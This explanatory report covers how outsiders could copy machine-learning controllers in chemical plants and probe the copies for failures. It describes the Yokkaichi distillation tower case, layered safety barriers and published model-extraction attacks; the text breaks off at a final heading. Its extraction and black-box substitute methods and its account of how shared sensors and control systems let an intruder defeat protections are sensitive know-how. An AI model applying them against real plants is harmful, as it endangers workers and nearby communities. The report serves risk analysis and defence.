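# Copied industrial AI controllers: how outsiders could find and exploit their failures in chemical and pharmaceutical plants

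## How AI controls a process, and what counts as a copy

Chemical and pharmaceutical plants run under automatic control. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and a controller, which is a program or device, uses those measurements to adjust the valves, heaters and pumps. Engineers call the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office computing. In most plants, an engineer wrote the rule the controller follows. In some, the controller is now a machine-learning model that learned its rule from plant data or through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward, usually on a simulator).

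Any controller has failure points, conditions under which its output is wrong or dangerous. Plant staff look for them in testing and discover others over years of operation. An outsider with a copy of the controller's behaviour can also look for them, off site, as often as they like and without setting off an alarm. How much this helps the outsider depends on what the copy reproduces and on which other safeguards could keep a controller's mistake from causing an accident.

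### The control loop

Take a tank of water that should stay at 60 °C. A thermometer supplies the measurement. The controller compares it with the setpoint, the target value of 60, and moves a valve that lets hot water through a coil inside the tank. Suppose the rule is to hold the valve 40 per cent open at 60 degrees and to open it five percentage points further for every degree that the water falls short:

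valve opening (%) = 40 + 5 × (60 − measured temperature)

Somebody now draws off warm water, and cold water replaces it. This is a disturbance, a change that comes from outside the loop. The thermometer reads 57, the valve goes to 55 per cent, the water warms up and the valve moves back. If the draw continues, the temperature settles slightly below 60, because under this simple rule the valve stays wider open only while the water is too cold. Practical controllers add a term for the accumulated error, which closes the gap. NIST's *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the same cycle in general terms. A disturbance changes the process, the sensors send new signals, and the controller acts again. The loop is closed when the controller's outputs act on the process without a person entering them.

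If the thermometer sticks at 57, the valve stays at 55 per cent while the water goes on warming, because the controller is applying a correct rule to a false measurement. A learned controller shares this weakness and has another, because its rule came from recorded data or simulated runs, which never cover every situation. If none of them included a hot afternoon when the incoming water is already lukewarm and nobody draws any, the controller's output on such an afternoon is hard to predict. Anyone can use the formula above to work out what the valve will do at any temperature, but finding out what a neural network will do mostly requires running it, which is why a copy is worth having.

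### Where AI enters the loop

In its most limited role, the AI only advises, and a person decides whether to act on its output. Evonik Oxeno, a German producer of chemicals built on four carbon atoms, put AI models into live operation at Marl and Antwerp, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* of November 2026. The models draw on more than a million earlier simulations and recommend operating conditions within seconds, far faster than a full simulation. Operators review the recommendations before they change anything. Daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6 per cent on average after the company introduced a dashboard based on the models, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. At the TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a Honeywell assistant forecasts problems. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies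 pilots control room AI* reports five successful forecasts, on average 12 minutes ahead of the alarm, which is encouraging but a very small sample.

AI's second role is to estimate quantities that are slow or expensive to measure, such as the purity of a product that has to be tested in a laboratory. A soft sensor is a model that infers such a quantity from instruments that give continuous readings. *Transferring Graph Neural Networks for Soft Sensor Modeling using Process Topologies* (2025) addresses how to transfer these models from one process to another, and it cites earlier work in which a neural network estimates the viscosity of drilling fluids. If a controller acts on the estimate, an error in it has the same effect as the stuck thermometer.

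AI can also choose setpoints. Industrial control loops are often nested. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes supervisory controllers that send setpoints to local ones, which do the fast work. A supervisory AI might set the tank to 55 degrees overnight and leave the old formula to move the valve. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) stays close to this arrangement. It uses reinforcement learning to improve a plant's operating recipe but keeps the recipe's structure and simple linear controllers, partly so that the humans who still supervise most chemical processes can follow the result. It also notes that ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with hard constraints, which are limits the process must never cross.

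In the most direct role, the model moves the valves itself, as it does on a distillation tower at ENEOS Materials in Japan. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, the control company Yokogawa uses several reinforcement-learning agents to run the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas. *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, in Engineer Live, reports that the engineers built a high-fidelity simulator, trained the agents on it, tested them against a wide range of disturbances, and then introduced them to the unit one subsection at a time. They left the plant's existing safety and interlock functions in place. Preliminary figures show 10–15 per cent less use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5 per cent less use of power. The article also says the agents coped with situations that their training did not explicitly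 include, a claim that an outsider with a copy could test.

Closed-loop AI is still uncommon. In WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026), the petrochemical company Borouge announced only a proof of concept for autonomous operation and listed only potential gains. Large language models are rarely used for this kind of control. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, say companies use them mainly on the business side and advise strongly against letting them make safety decisions. They also urge caution with any AI that directly influences control, since a problem can grow before operators notice it.

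### The layers around the loop

A plant has protections that don't depend on its controller being right. *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, from ABB, which supplies such equipment, describes these protections as layers, from the design of the process to the emergency services. The water tank can have most of these layers.

The basic control layer is the control loop itself. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells plants to treat a failure of this layer as part of how an accident starts, and not to count the layer as protection. An AI controller belongs to this layer, however good it is.

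Next, an alarm rings at 70 degrees and an operator goes to look. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten, or one time in a hundred where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

An interlock blocks a command that could start a hazard, whether the command comes from a person or the control system, so an AI controller cannot override it. For example, an interlock might keep the heating valve shut whenever the tank is nearly empty.

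A safety instrumented system is separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. For the tank, this would be a second thermometer, with its own logic and valve, that cuts off the heat at 85 degrees. Chemical reactions can be harder to protect than water because some give off their own heat. The safety system may then have to keep cooling water flowing, which makes it depend on pumps and power.

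Relief devices are the last layer of protection before a vessel ruptures. For storage tanks, HSE's *Relief systems / vent systems* assigns everyday venting to relief valves and emergency venting to bursting discs, which are plates that break at a known pressure. The discs have no software, so a false reading cannot affect them.

These layers give more protection the more independent they are of each other. NIST notes that engineers used to keep safety instrumented systems physically and logically separate from the control system, but some modern designs let the two communicate or combine them in one device. HSE warns that identically designed control processors that check one another are extremely vulnerable to common-mode failure, in which one cause disables all of them. The same concern applies to learned models, because two installations of the same trained controller will make the same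 mistake on the same input, so the second can't catch the first's error.

### Five kinds of copy

A copy is anything that reproduces the behaviour of a controller or a process well enough to experiment on. In the table below, a digital twin is a simulator of one particular plant that is updated with live data.

| Kind of copy | Fidelity | How an outsider could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Exact for the controller, until the owner retrains it | Theft from the plant, the vendor or a cloud host |
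| Imitation trained on observed behaviour | Good near the situations observed, guesswork elsewhere | Records of the controller's inputs and outputs, or a chance to query it |
| Process simulator or digital twin | As good as its equations and data, often weakest in abnormal conditions | Theft of the owner's version, or construction from published chemistry and engineering |
| Duplicate equipment | Very high for the device, low for the plant around it | Purchase, new or second-hand |
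| The same commercial product | Exact for the shared software, nothing on local settings or training | An ordinary purchase |

The first two rows describe copies of a controller and the third describes a copy of a process. An outsider usually needs both. With the controller alone, an outsider can find inputs that produce strange outputs, but can't tell whether those outputs matter. The water in the tank may warm by only a degree before the controller corrects it at the next measurement. To see where a mistake leads, the outsider has to connect the controller to a model of its process. The simulator on which a company trained its controller is therefore valuable to steal. If it was accurate enough to train the Fadhili agents, it is probably accurate enough to search for their failures, at least within the range of conditions that its builders modelled.

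Imitation, the second row, is also ordinary engineering. Evonik's models are fast approximations of a slower simulator, built from that simulator's outputs. When an outsider does the same to someone else's model, security researchers call it model extraction. The outsider has to get enough of the model's inputs and outputs, which may be less private than they look. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that process readings such as temperatures, pressures and flow rates, which otherwise soon stop being useful, can persist in statistical form inside a model trained on them. A stolen model may therefore reveal information about the plant as well as the controller.

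The copy in the bottom row is the easiest to get and would reveal the least. Somebody who bought the control system used at Fadhili, together with Yokogawa's learning algorithm, would have the method but not the agents, which learned their behaviour from a simulator of that one unit. The buyer could learn how the software handles a lost signal, for example, but little about when the Fadhili controller goes wrong. A more faithful copy is generally harder to get, but stealing the model files avoids that trade-off, which is why RAND, an American research institute, has remarked that stolen models can serve as training ranges.

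### From a failure point to an accident

A copy of the controller can give an attacker only knowledge of a failure point. To cause harm, the attacker also needs a way to create the condition that triggers the failure, and the barriers that would stop the harm must be missing or not working.

An accident that involved no AI and no attacker shows how separate these are. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England was filling with petrol. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account of the causes, the level gauge stuck at 03:05 the next morning and kept showing the same level. The gauge's three alarms stayed silent because they used the same false reading. An independent switch higher up should have closed the valves, but its lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The contractor that installed the switch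 thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off. Petrol began to spill at 05:37. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded shortly after six, injuring over 40 people.

The failure point was the control room's reliance on alarms from a single gauge, which a good simulation of the depot could have revealed. The trigger was that the gauge stuck while fuel was still coming in. The missing barrier was the switch. An outsider could not have learned about the padlock from any copy, since the depot's own staff did not know that the switch was inoperable. *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes another plant where the pressure control was in manual, the high-pressure interlock was in bypass and the relief valves were disabled, all because the site habitually put production first. Which barriers are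 working therefore changes with maintenance and habit. An attacker would need information from inside the plant to learn their state on a given day and to find a way to influence what the controller reads. Both tasks expose the attacker to discovery, unlike the search on the copy.

A copy does change the risk calculation. HSE lets a plant claim no better than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, or roughly one in eleven years of continuous running. If the operator then misses the alarm one time in ten, and the automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred (a figure assumed here for illustration), all three failures coincide about once in 11,000 years. That figure assumes the control system fails by accident, only as often as its trigger happens to occur. If an attacker causes the trigger deliberately, the control system's failure rate no longer matters,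 and each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of getting past both the operator and the shutdown. A failure so unusual that no test or year of operation has ever triggered it adds very little accidental risk, but it is useful to an attacker because nobody has had a reason to correct it.

Even the one-in-a-thousand figure depends on the barriers failing independently of each other and of the attacker, but an attacker may try to disable one or wait until it is out of service. NIST similarly says that the redundancy built into widely spread control systems may not suffice against a malicious attack. The attacker still has to produce the trigger in a real plant, though, and a shutdown system with its own sensors and valve will cut the heat at 85 degrees however well the attacker knows the controller.

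## An AI controller in a working chemical plant: ENEOS Materials

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used a reinforcement-learning controller to move two valves on a distillation tower at Yokkaichi since January 2022. The tower purifies butadiene, a raw material for the rubber. Distillation separates substances by boiling point, and the impurities boil at nearly the same temperature as butadiene, so the tower works well only if the liquid inside stays at a steady level. Waste heat supplies part of the energy, and steam, which costs money, supplies the rest. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, before the AI, operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level and use as much waste heat as possible. The article was produced with support from Yokogawa, which supplied the AI.

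The plant's earlier attempts to automate the job had failed. The usual method, PID control, is the water tank's formula with two more terms, one for the accumulated error and one for how fast the error is changing. It works poorly when there are several disturbances at once, and at Yokkaichi a rain shower can cool the equipment while the feed's composition is changing. Advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict the process and choose setpoints, didn't solve the problem either. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said the company looked for a task like this one and left alone the loops where the older methods already worked. The choice probably made the project safer as well as more useful, because when people can run a tower with one adjustment every 15 minutes, they usually have some time to notice a bad adjustment.

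### From simulator to closed loop

The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. The team first built a dynamic simulator, a program that calculates how the tower changes over time. Yokogawa (2022) describes a plant model generated from the tower's design information, while Control Global mentions plant data. Both accounts can be true, because engineers commonly take the equations from the design and then adjust them to match plant data.

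The controller learned on this simulator. It tried valve movements, received a score for the results and gradually made high-scoring movements more often. The formula for the score is called the reward function. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the learning algorithm with Yokogawa, regards the design of this function as the key to the method. For example, a reward that counted only the steam saved would train a controller to give the tower too little heat, so the reward also has to count the liquid level and the product quality.

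Engineers then checked the trained model against past operating data, looking at what it would have done when problems occurred. They also ran it on live data to check whether its outputs were stable and whether experienced operators were satisfied with them. When the model's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.

For the next six months the model only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers. The tower never received the settings they rejected, so those months tested the model on the real tower only with operators screening its recommendations.

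The team closed the loop on 17 January 2022, and the model began moving the valves itself within rule-based limits that it could not override. Sakura said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier." The DCS alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and operators could stop the AI at any time.

### What the companies report

The first run lasted 35 days (840 hours) and ended on 21 February. Operators working at their old pace would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. The companies report that nobody had to take over and that all of the product met its specification. But the operators were nervous. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of.

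After a maintenance shutdown, a more stable version of the model replaced the earlier one in April 2022. It ran for most of a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C across the seasons, before ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. By 2026 the AI had been in use for more than four years, and Sakura attributed no problems to the model.

The companies also claim that steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 40 per cent compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not apply to the plant's total steam use and may not apply to the whole tower's. The companies reported all of these results themselves, and one of the two sells the technology.

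Four years without a failure is a good record but only limited evidence about rare failures. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the upper limit on that rate at 95 per cent confidence is about three divided by the length of the failure-free run, so the true rate could be as high as three failures in four years. The AI would have to run for some 34 years without a dangerous failure to demonstrate the rate that HSE allows a plant to claim for an ordinary control system, which is one dangerous failure in about eleven years. The record also covers only the conditions that happened to occur at Yokkaichi, whereas someone searching a copy for failures can choose the conditions.

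### What an outsider could copy

The simulator would show an outsider how the tower responds to any valve movement its builders modelled, including movements no operator would try on the real equipment. It is the only item from the project that could show whether a strange output from the AI has any serious effect. It also ages, because the plant changes. The 2023 release mentions modifications during a routine shutdown, and a simulator stolen before such work would be wrong about whatever the engineers had altered.

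Anyone with a copy of the trained model could find out which valve settings the AI chooses for any set of readings. The copy stays exact for as long as the plant uses the same version. Yokogawa presents it as a strength that the same model could remain in use after the modifications, but this also keeps a stolen copy useful for longer. A copy of a retired version can become current again too, since staff working on a new model said they would return to the existing one if the new one failed.

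The logs are material for a copy. The project used Yokogawa's data-logging software, and a log that pairs the tower's readings with the valve settings that followed is what somebody needs to train an imitation. If the model gave advice every 15 minutes, the six months of advice alone would come to about 17,500 such pairs. Nearly all of them would come from normal operation, so the imitation would be least reliable in the unusual conditions where failures are most likely. A record of the advice that operators rejected, if the team kept one, would be more revealing, because it would list the situations in which experienced people thought the AI was wrong.

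The rule-based limits are easy to overlook, since they contain no AI. But the valves at Yokkaichi respond to the AI and the limits together, and an outsider who copied only the AI would find many bad outputs that the limits would never let through. With the limits in hand, the outsider could discard those and concentrate on the rest. The limits also record what the plant's engineers consider dangerous, which is a form of process knowledge.

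At least two companies have handled this material. JSR supplied detailed information about the plant, and Yokogawa built and maintained the AI system. Because of the pandemic, the teams exchanged data and held weekly meetings online, and met in person only at the final debriefing. An intruder might therefore find some of this material at Yokogawa without entering the plant's network. Nine government agencies addressed how to limit such exposure in their December 2025 guidance.

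### How limits contain a bad output

An output limit is a rule, placed between the AI and the process, that rejects any value outside a fixed range or replaces it with the nearest value inside the range. A rate limit restricts how much a value can change in a given time. Both are ordinary program code that an engineer can read and test completely, and they work the same way whether the AI made a mistake, received a false reading or was taken over by an attacker.

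Suppose an AI chooses the setpoint of a hot-water loop that is running at 80 °C, and it suddenly asks for 95. The output limit is 90 °C and the rate limit is 1 °C a minute. The first reduces the request to 90, and the second makes the setpoint climb there in steps, so that after t minutes

setpoint = 80 + t, up to a maximum of 90

The setpoint takes ten minutes to reach 90. If the heater can warm the water by 5 °C a minute and the water follows the setpoint closely, the two limits have these effects, separately and together:

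| Limits in force | Highest temperature | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 °C | 3 minutes |
| Output limit only | 90 °C | 2 minutes |
| Rate limit only | 95 °C | 15 minutes |
| Both | 90 °C | 10 minutes |

The output limit lowers the peak temperature, and the rate limit slows the climb so that operators have more time to respond. An operator who notices the climb after four minutes and switches to manual can hold the water near 84 degrees. If nobody notices, an alarm set at 85 degrees goes off at about the fifth minute, five minutes before the peak. If nobody responds, the water settles at 90 degrees, a temperature the engineers chose because the loop can withstand it.

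Rate limits slow down good decisions as much as bad ones. If the loop had to cool from 90 to 80 quickly, the same rule would make that take ten minutes too. Engineers can fix this for hot water by allowing faster movement downwards, but the level in a distillation tower may have no safe direction, because too much liquid and too little can both cause trouble.

An interlock blocks an action altogether rather than limiting a value. If an interlock keeps the heater off unless the pump is running, the AI can't heat still water in the pipe, whatever setpoint it sends.

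Operator takeover is the most flexible of these protections but probably the hardest to rely on. Staff at Yokkaichi said that if something goes wrong, they can stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. For this tower, that used to mean a person adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, which operators have practiced much less since 2022. As the phone calls during the first run suggest, operators also can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar movement by the AI is clever or wrong, and they become more likely to ignore such movements each time one turns out well.

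Staff at many plants don't know how long they could run them by hand. The SANS Institute, an American organisation that trains security staff, surveyed 696 practitioners in industrial security in 2026. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that only 15 per cent said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control, and 40 per cent did not know. Running without central control is harder than switching off one AI while the DCS keeps working, but a plant might have to do it if an intrusion reached the DCS too. In the same survey, 68 per cent said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. Veterans are also the people most likely to remember how a tower behaves in manual.

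### What the limits miss

Limits on individual outputs can still allow a dangerous combination. Suppose a rule lets a shower's hot and cold valves each open anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent. The shower is pleasant with both valves at 90, but it scalds with the hot valve at 90 and the cold valve at 10, even though both settings obey the rule. This matters at Yokkaichi because the staff value the AI for handling combinations. They told Yokogawa that the AI can operate two valves at the same time, which a person cannot do.

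The number of possible combinations of valve positions grows very quickly with the number of valves. ENEOS Corporation, which bought the rubber business from JSR, runs a separate AI system with the software company Preferred Networks on a crude-oil distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery. The system monitors 24 key operational factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world’s first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024). If a tester distinguished ten positions for each valve, two valves would give 100 combinations and thirteen would give ten trillion, too many to test on the plant or on a copy.

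Checking the result works better. A thermometer in the shower's mixed water would catch every scalding combination, including the ones nobody had thought of. On a distillation tower, an alarm on the liquid level does the same for any pair of valve positions that upsets the level. Duration needs a separate check. The hot-water loop may withstand 90 degrees for an afternoon but still wear out its seals if the AI keeps it there for a year, and neither the output limit nor the rate limit would catch this.

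Checks on the result depend on the sensor. If the hot-water loop's thermometer reads ten degrees low, the controller will heat the water to 100 degrees, where it boils, to reach a permitted setpoint of 90. The output limit will have worked correctly, because it restricts only the setpoint the AI can choose, not the water's actual temperature. An alarm connected to the same thermometer will stay silent, as the alarms at Buncefield did.

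Sharing a sensor makes two protections more likely to fail together. With the failure rates assumed earlier, an operator's alarm response and an automatic shutdown both fail one time in a thousand, as long as they are independent. If both rely on a single thermometer that is wrong one time in 200, they also both fail whenever it is wrong, which raises the combined rate to about one in 170, roughly six times higher. Making the shutdown logic more reliable would hardly help, because most of the remaining risk comes from the thermometer. A second thermometer of a different make, wired only to the shutdown, would remove most of that risk.

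Shared computers and networks create the same dependence, but here an attacker can cause the failure on purpose. If the rate limit runs on the same server as the AI, an intruder who controls the server can change both. At Yokkaichi the AI sends its commands through the DCS, which also contains various interlocks and works with the emergency shutdown devices. Using the existing DCS gave the AI protections the plant already trusted, but an intruder with full control of the DCS might be able to affect the valves and some of the interlocks together. Only the protections with their own hardware would then remain. An intruder can reach even separate hardware if it has a network connection, as Triton, malware aimed at a petrochemical plant's safety controllers, showed in 2017.

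### How common such systems are

The Kawasaki refinery has run its crude-oil unit under AI control since January 2024. An earlier system on a butadiene extraction unit there has been in continuous operation since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). The Fadhili gas plant followed in 2025, using the same learning algorithm as the Yokkaichi plant. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that a detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

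Surveys suggest that AI with some path into control systems is used far beyond these few named plants. A second SANS survey, presented in October 2026 as SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), covered AI in industrial settings. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), 37 per cent of organisations have deployed or are piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI systems already in operation, 26 per cent can send data or commands to the control system, usually through the cloud. A further 26 per cent of respondents were unsure whether theirs could.

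The 37 per cent includes pilots and optimisation tools that don't control equipment. Help Net Security gives no sample size for the survey and doesn't say which respondents the second 26 per cent refers to. OPSWAT, which sponsored the SANS webcast on the results, sells industrial security products. If both 26 per cent figures refer to operational deployments, the owners of only about half of those systems could be confident that the AI cannot send commands. Multiplying 37 per cent by 26 per cent suggests that at most about one organisation in ten knows it has AI that can send commands, and the uncertain answers could at most double that share.

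The uncertainty arises because different companies may supply the AI platform, the cloud host and the control equipment, and the SANS report found that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. The survey's author, Michael Hoffman, recommends checks between the AI and the controller, similar to those at Yokkaichi, that reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap the speed of change, flag anything outside the normal range and require a person's approval for safety-related changes. A plant can add these checks only to the command paths it knows about. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) summarises another 2026 survey, sponsored by security vendors, in which only 11.9 per cent of respondents had made and checked a formal list of the AI decisions that could directly affect the process, its safety systems or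 the plant's ability to keep running.

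## Reconstructing a controller from its behaviour

An outsider who cannot steal a controller's files may still be able to work out its rule from a record of its behaviour. This is called model extraction, and for a simple controller it takes only school algebra. For a neural network, the outsider needs either a way to query it or a lot of knowledge about how its owner trained it.

### A tank and three observations

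Take a tank with water running in at the top and a drain valve at the bottom. The controller opens the valve further when the level rises or when more water comes in, according to the rule

valve opening (%) = a × level + b × inflow + c

An outsider has guessed the form of the rule but doesn't know the numbers a, b and c. A log of the tank's operation contains these three entries:

| Level (m) | Inflow (L/min) | Valve opening (%) |
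|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 45 |
| 1.0 | 14 | 43 |

When the level rose from 1.0 to 1.2 m at the same inflow, the valve opened ten points further, so a is 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50. When the inflow rose from 10 to 14 L/min at the same level, the valve opened eight points further, so b is 8 ÷ 4 = 2. Putting both numbers into the top row gives 35 = 50 + 20 + c, so c is −35. The outsider can now calculate the valve opening for any level and inflow.

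The calculation works because the level and the inflow each changed on their own at some point. Suppose instead that the inflow in litres per minute is always ten times the level in metres. The rule then shrinks to

valve opening (%) = (a + 10b) × level + c

and a log of any length shows only that a + 10b = 70. Many different rules fit it perfectly. Here are three, all with c = −35:

| Rule | Opening at 1.2 m and 12 L/min | Opening at 1.0 m and 14 L/min |
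|---|---|---|
| a = 50, b = 2 | 49% | 43% |
| a = 70, b = 0 | 49% | 35% |
| a = 0, b = 7 | 49% | 63% |

The middle column shows an ordinary moment, when all three agree. The right-hand column shows a burst of extra inflow, which would immediately reveal how they differ, but someone who can only watch has to wait for a burst to happen.

A copied rule can have the right numbers and still be wrong outside the range of the observations. At 2.5 m and 20 L/min, it predicts a valve opening of 130 per cent, which is impossible. The real controller probably stops at 100 per cent, but an engineer may also have programmed it to shut the inlet or sound an alarm. Entries from around 1 m don't show which of these it does.

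Measurement error makes this harder, especially in a plant that runs steadily. Suppose the recorded change in valve opening can be wrong by one point. With levels 0.2 m apart, that error moves the estimate of a from 50 to 45 or 55. If the controller keeps the level within a 0.02 m range, the same error moves the estimate to 0 or 100. A long log helps because random errors average out, but it has no data on situations that never arose, and a good controller lets fewer unusual situations arise.

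### Asking instead of watching

An outsider who can query a model can send in a level of 1.0 and an inflow of 14 and read the answer, without waiting for a burst of inflow. Companies that sell predictions over the internet allow such queries through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang, Juels and colleagues (2016) used these APIs to extract models from BigML and Amazon.

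Their equation-solving attack is close to the tank calculation. It works on models with a logistic output, which add up weighted inputs and squeeze the total into a probability p between 0 and 1. The squeezing formula is public, so an attacker can undo it:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a × input 1 + b × input 2 + c

Each query then gives one equation, and three well-chosen queries are enough to find a, b and c. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, Tramèr and colleagues devised another algorithm that finds the path to each answer. They also considered a service that returns only a label, such as "yes" or "no", without the probability. An attacker can still train a copy on the labels, but less effectively. By the same logic, a log that records "43 per cent" reveals more about a controller than one that records only "open".

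A large neural network has too many unknowns for this kind of algebra, but an outsider may be content with a substitute, a separate model that gives mostly the same answers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained substitutes in rounds. They queried the target with a few inputs and trained a first substitute on the answers. Then they calculated which change to each input would most alter the substitute's answer, made new inputs by moving in that direction, and queried the target with those. This concentrates the queries where the answer is likely to change, which a random sample would mostly miss.

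Eight hundred queries were enough to build substitutes that could be used to attack models hosted by Amazon and Google. Inputs designed to fool the substitute also fooled the original 96.19 per cent of the time at Amazon and 88.94 per cent at Google, an early demonstration that such attacks transfer between models. The substitute doesn't have to be the same type of model as the target. A neural-network substitute gave the same label as a neural-network target for 89.28 per cent of inputs, and a much simpler logistic regression substitute matched a support vector machine, a different type of model, for 82.19 per cent.

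An attacker's success depends on which inputs they can supply as well as how many. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), the most straightforward attacks use data similar to the model's training data, although some researchers have succeeded with random data and carefully selected queries. For a plant controller, the obvious source of similar data would be the logs of another unit of the same type. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that an attacker can analyse the finished copy offline, where the original's access controls and usage limits don't apply. The owner can therefore limit the 800 queries used to build the copy, but cannot limit the millions of trials an attacker may later run on it.

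### Listing the candidates

Few plants answer questions from strangers, so an outsider who wants to copy a plant's controller will usually have to watch. Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, took this case and set themselves a demanding target. The state of a system is the set of numbers that describes its condition at one moment, such as the level and the inflow. They want a copy for which

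largest difference between the copy's action and the original's, over all states ≤ ψ

where ψ is a tolerance that the attacker picks. "All states" includes those the system has never visited. As the tank shows, observations alone can't deliver that, so the attacker in their study has further information. It includes an approximate reward function and an approximate model of the dynamics, meaning how the system responds to each action. From these the attacker can estimate the score that any given controller would have earned in training. The attacker also knows the layout of the neural network and the range in which its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) must lie. Finally, the attacker has a record of states and the actions that followed, with no say in which states it covers.

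The first phase is offline and involves no contact with the target. Reinforcement learning changes a network's parameters little by little in whatever direction raises the score, much as a walker in fog gets to the top of a hill by always stepping upwards. The landscape may have many hilltops, and which one the walker reaches depends on the starting point and the size of the steps. The attacker knows neither, so the plan is to map the landscape and list every place where the training could have ended:

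1. Lay a grid over the possible parameter settings and estimate the score at each point.
2. Nudge each parameter a little and see how much the score changes. This gives the slope in that direction.
3. Fit a smooth function to these slopes, to estimate them between the grid points as well.
4. Use a solver, a program that looks for values meeting a set of conditions, to find a setting where all the slopes are close to zero. Repeat the search, each time requiring the new setting to be at least a distance b from those already found, until the solver finds no more.

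The search ends only when every place where the slopes are zero lies within a distance b of some candidate on the list. The real controller sits at one of these places, so at least one candidate lies within b of it. Sajid and colleagues choose b small enough that two controllers this close together never differ by more than ψ in what they do. Under their assumptions, at least one candidate is therefore a good copy in every state, including states that nobody has observed, but the proof doesn't show which one.

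How long the list gets depends on how well the attacker knows the process. "Close to zero" in step 4 has to allow for errors in the estimated slopes, and one part of that allowance is

2 × (largest error in the estimated score) ÷ (size of the nudge)

In the experiments the nudge was 0.05, so any error in the score is multiplied by forty in the estimated slope. A larger nudge would amplify these errors less but approximate the slope less accurately. The worse the attacker's model of the process, the more settings the attacker has to accept as possible maxima of the score. These settings still include the good copy, but also many more bad ones.

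### Striking candidates off

In the second, online phase, the attacker goes through each observed state in the record, calculates what every remaining candidate would have done, and discards those that miss the real action by more than ψ. An observation of 43 per cent at 1.0 m and 14 L/min would rule out two of the three tank rules, leaving only the one with a = 50 and b = 2.

Sajid and colleagues tested the method on two standard reinforcement learning tasks. In one, a controller balances a pendulum upright, and the reward penalises tilt, speed and effort. In the other, a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth until it can climb the hill. It earns 100 points for reaching the top, minus a small penalty for acceleration. They repeated the online phase 25 times for each task, from different starting positions.

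| | Pendulum | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates after the offline phase | 2,047 | 9,136 |
| Observations in each run | 150 | 150 |
| Candidates left, on average | 4.24 | 6.13 |
| Fewest and most left in any run | 1 and 13 | 2 and 23 |
| Tolerance ψ | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Largest error of one survivor, over sampled states | 0.037 | 0.463 |

A short record thus eliminated more than 99 per cent of the candidates in every run. But the two tolerances are hard to compare. In the standard versions of these exercises, the pendulum's controller can choose any force from −2 to 2, and the car's can choose any acceleration from −1 to 1. If Sajid and colleagues kept those ranges, the pendulum copy had to be accurate to within about 1 per cent of its range, and the car copy only to within a little over a quarter of its range. A copy that far off might still get the car up the hill, but it would be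 only a rough guide to what the original does at any particular moment.

The mountain-car run described in detail ended with three surviving copies. Two stayed within the tolerance across the whole range of states. The third, number 3599 on the list, matched all 150 observations but exceeded the tolerance in states that the car had not visited. This is the same problem as the inflow that always follows the level, but in a trained network. An attacker who picked one of the three at random would have had a one-in-three chance of taking the bad copy, and could not have identified it from the record. They could run all three side by side to find where they disagree, but they would need to observe the real car in those states to learn which copies were right.

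### From a pendulum to a plant

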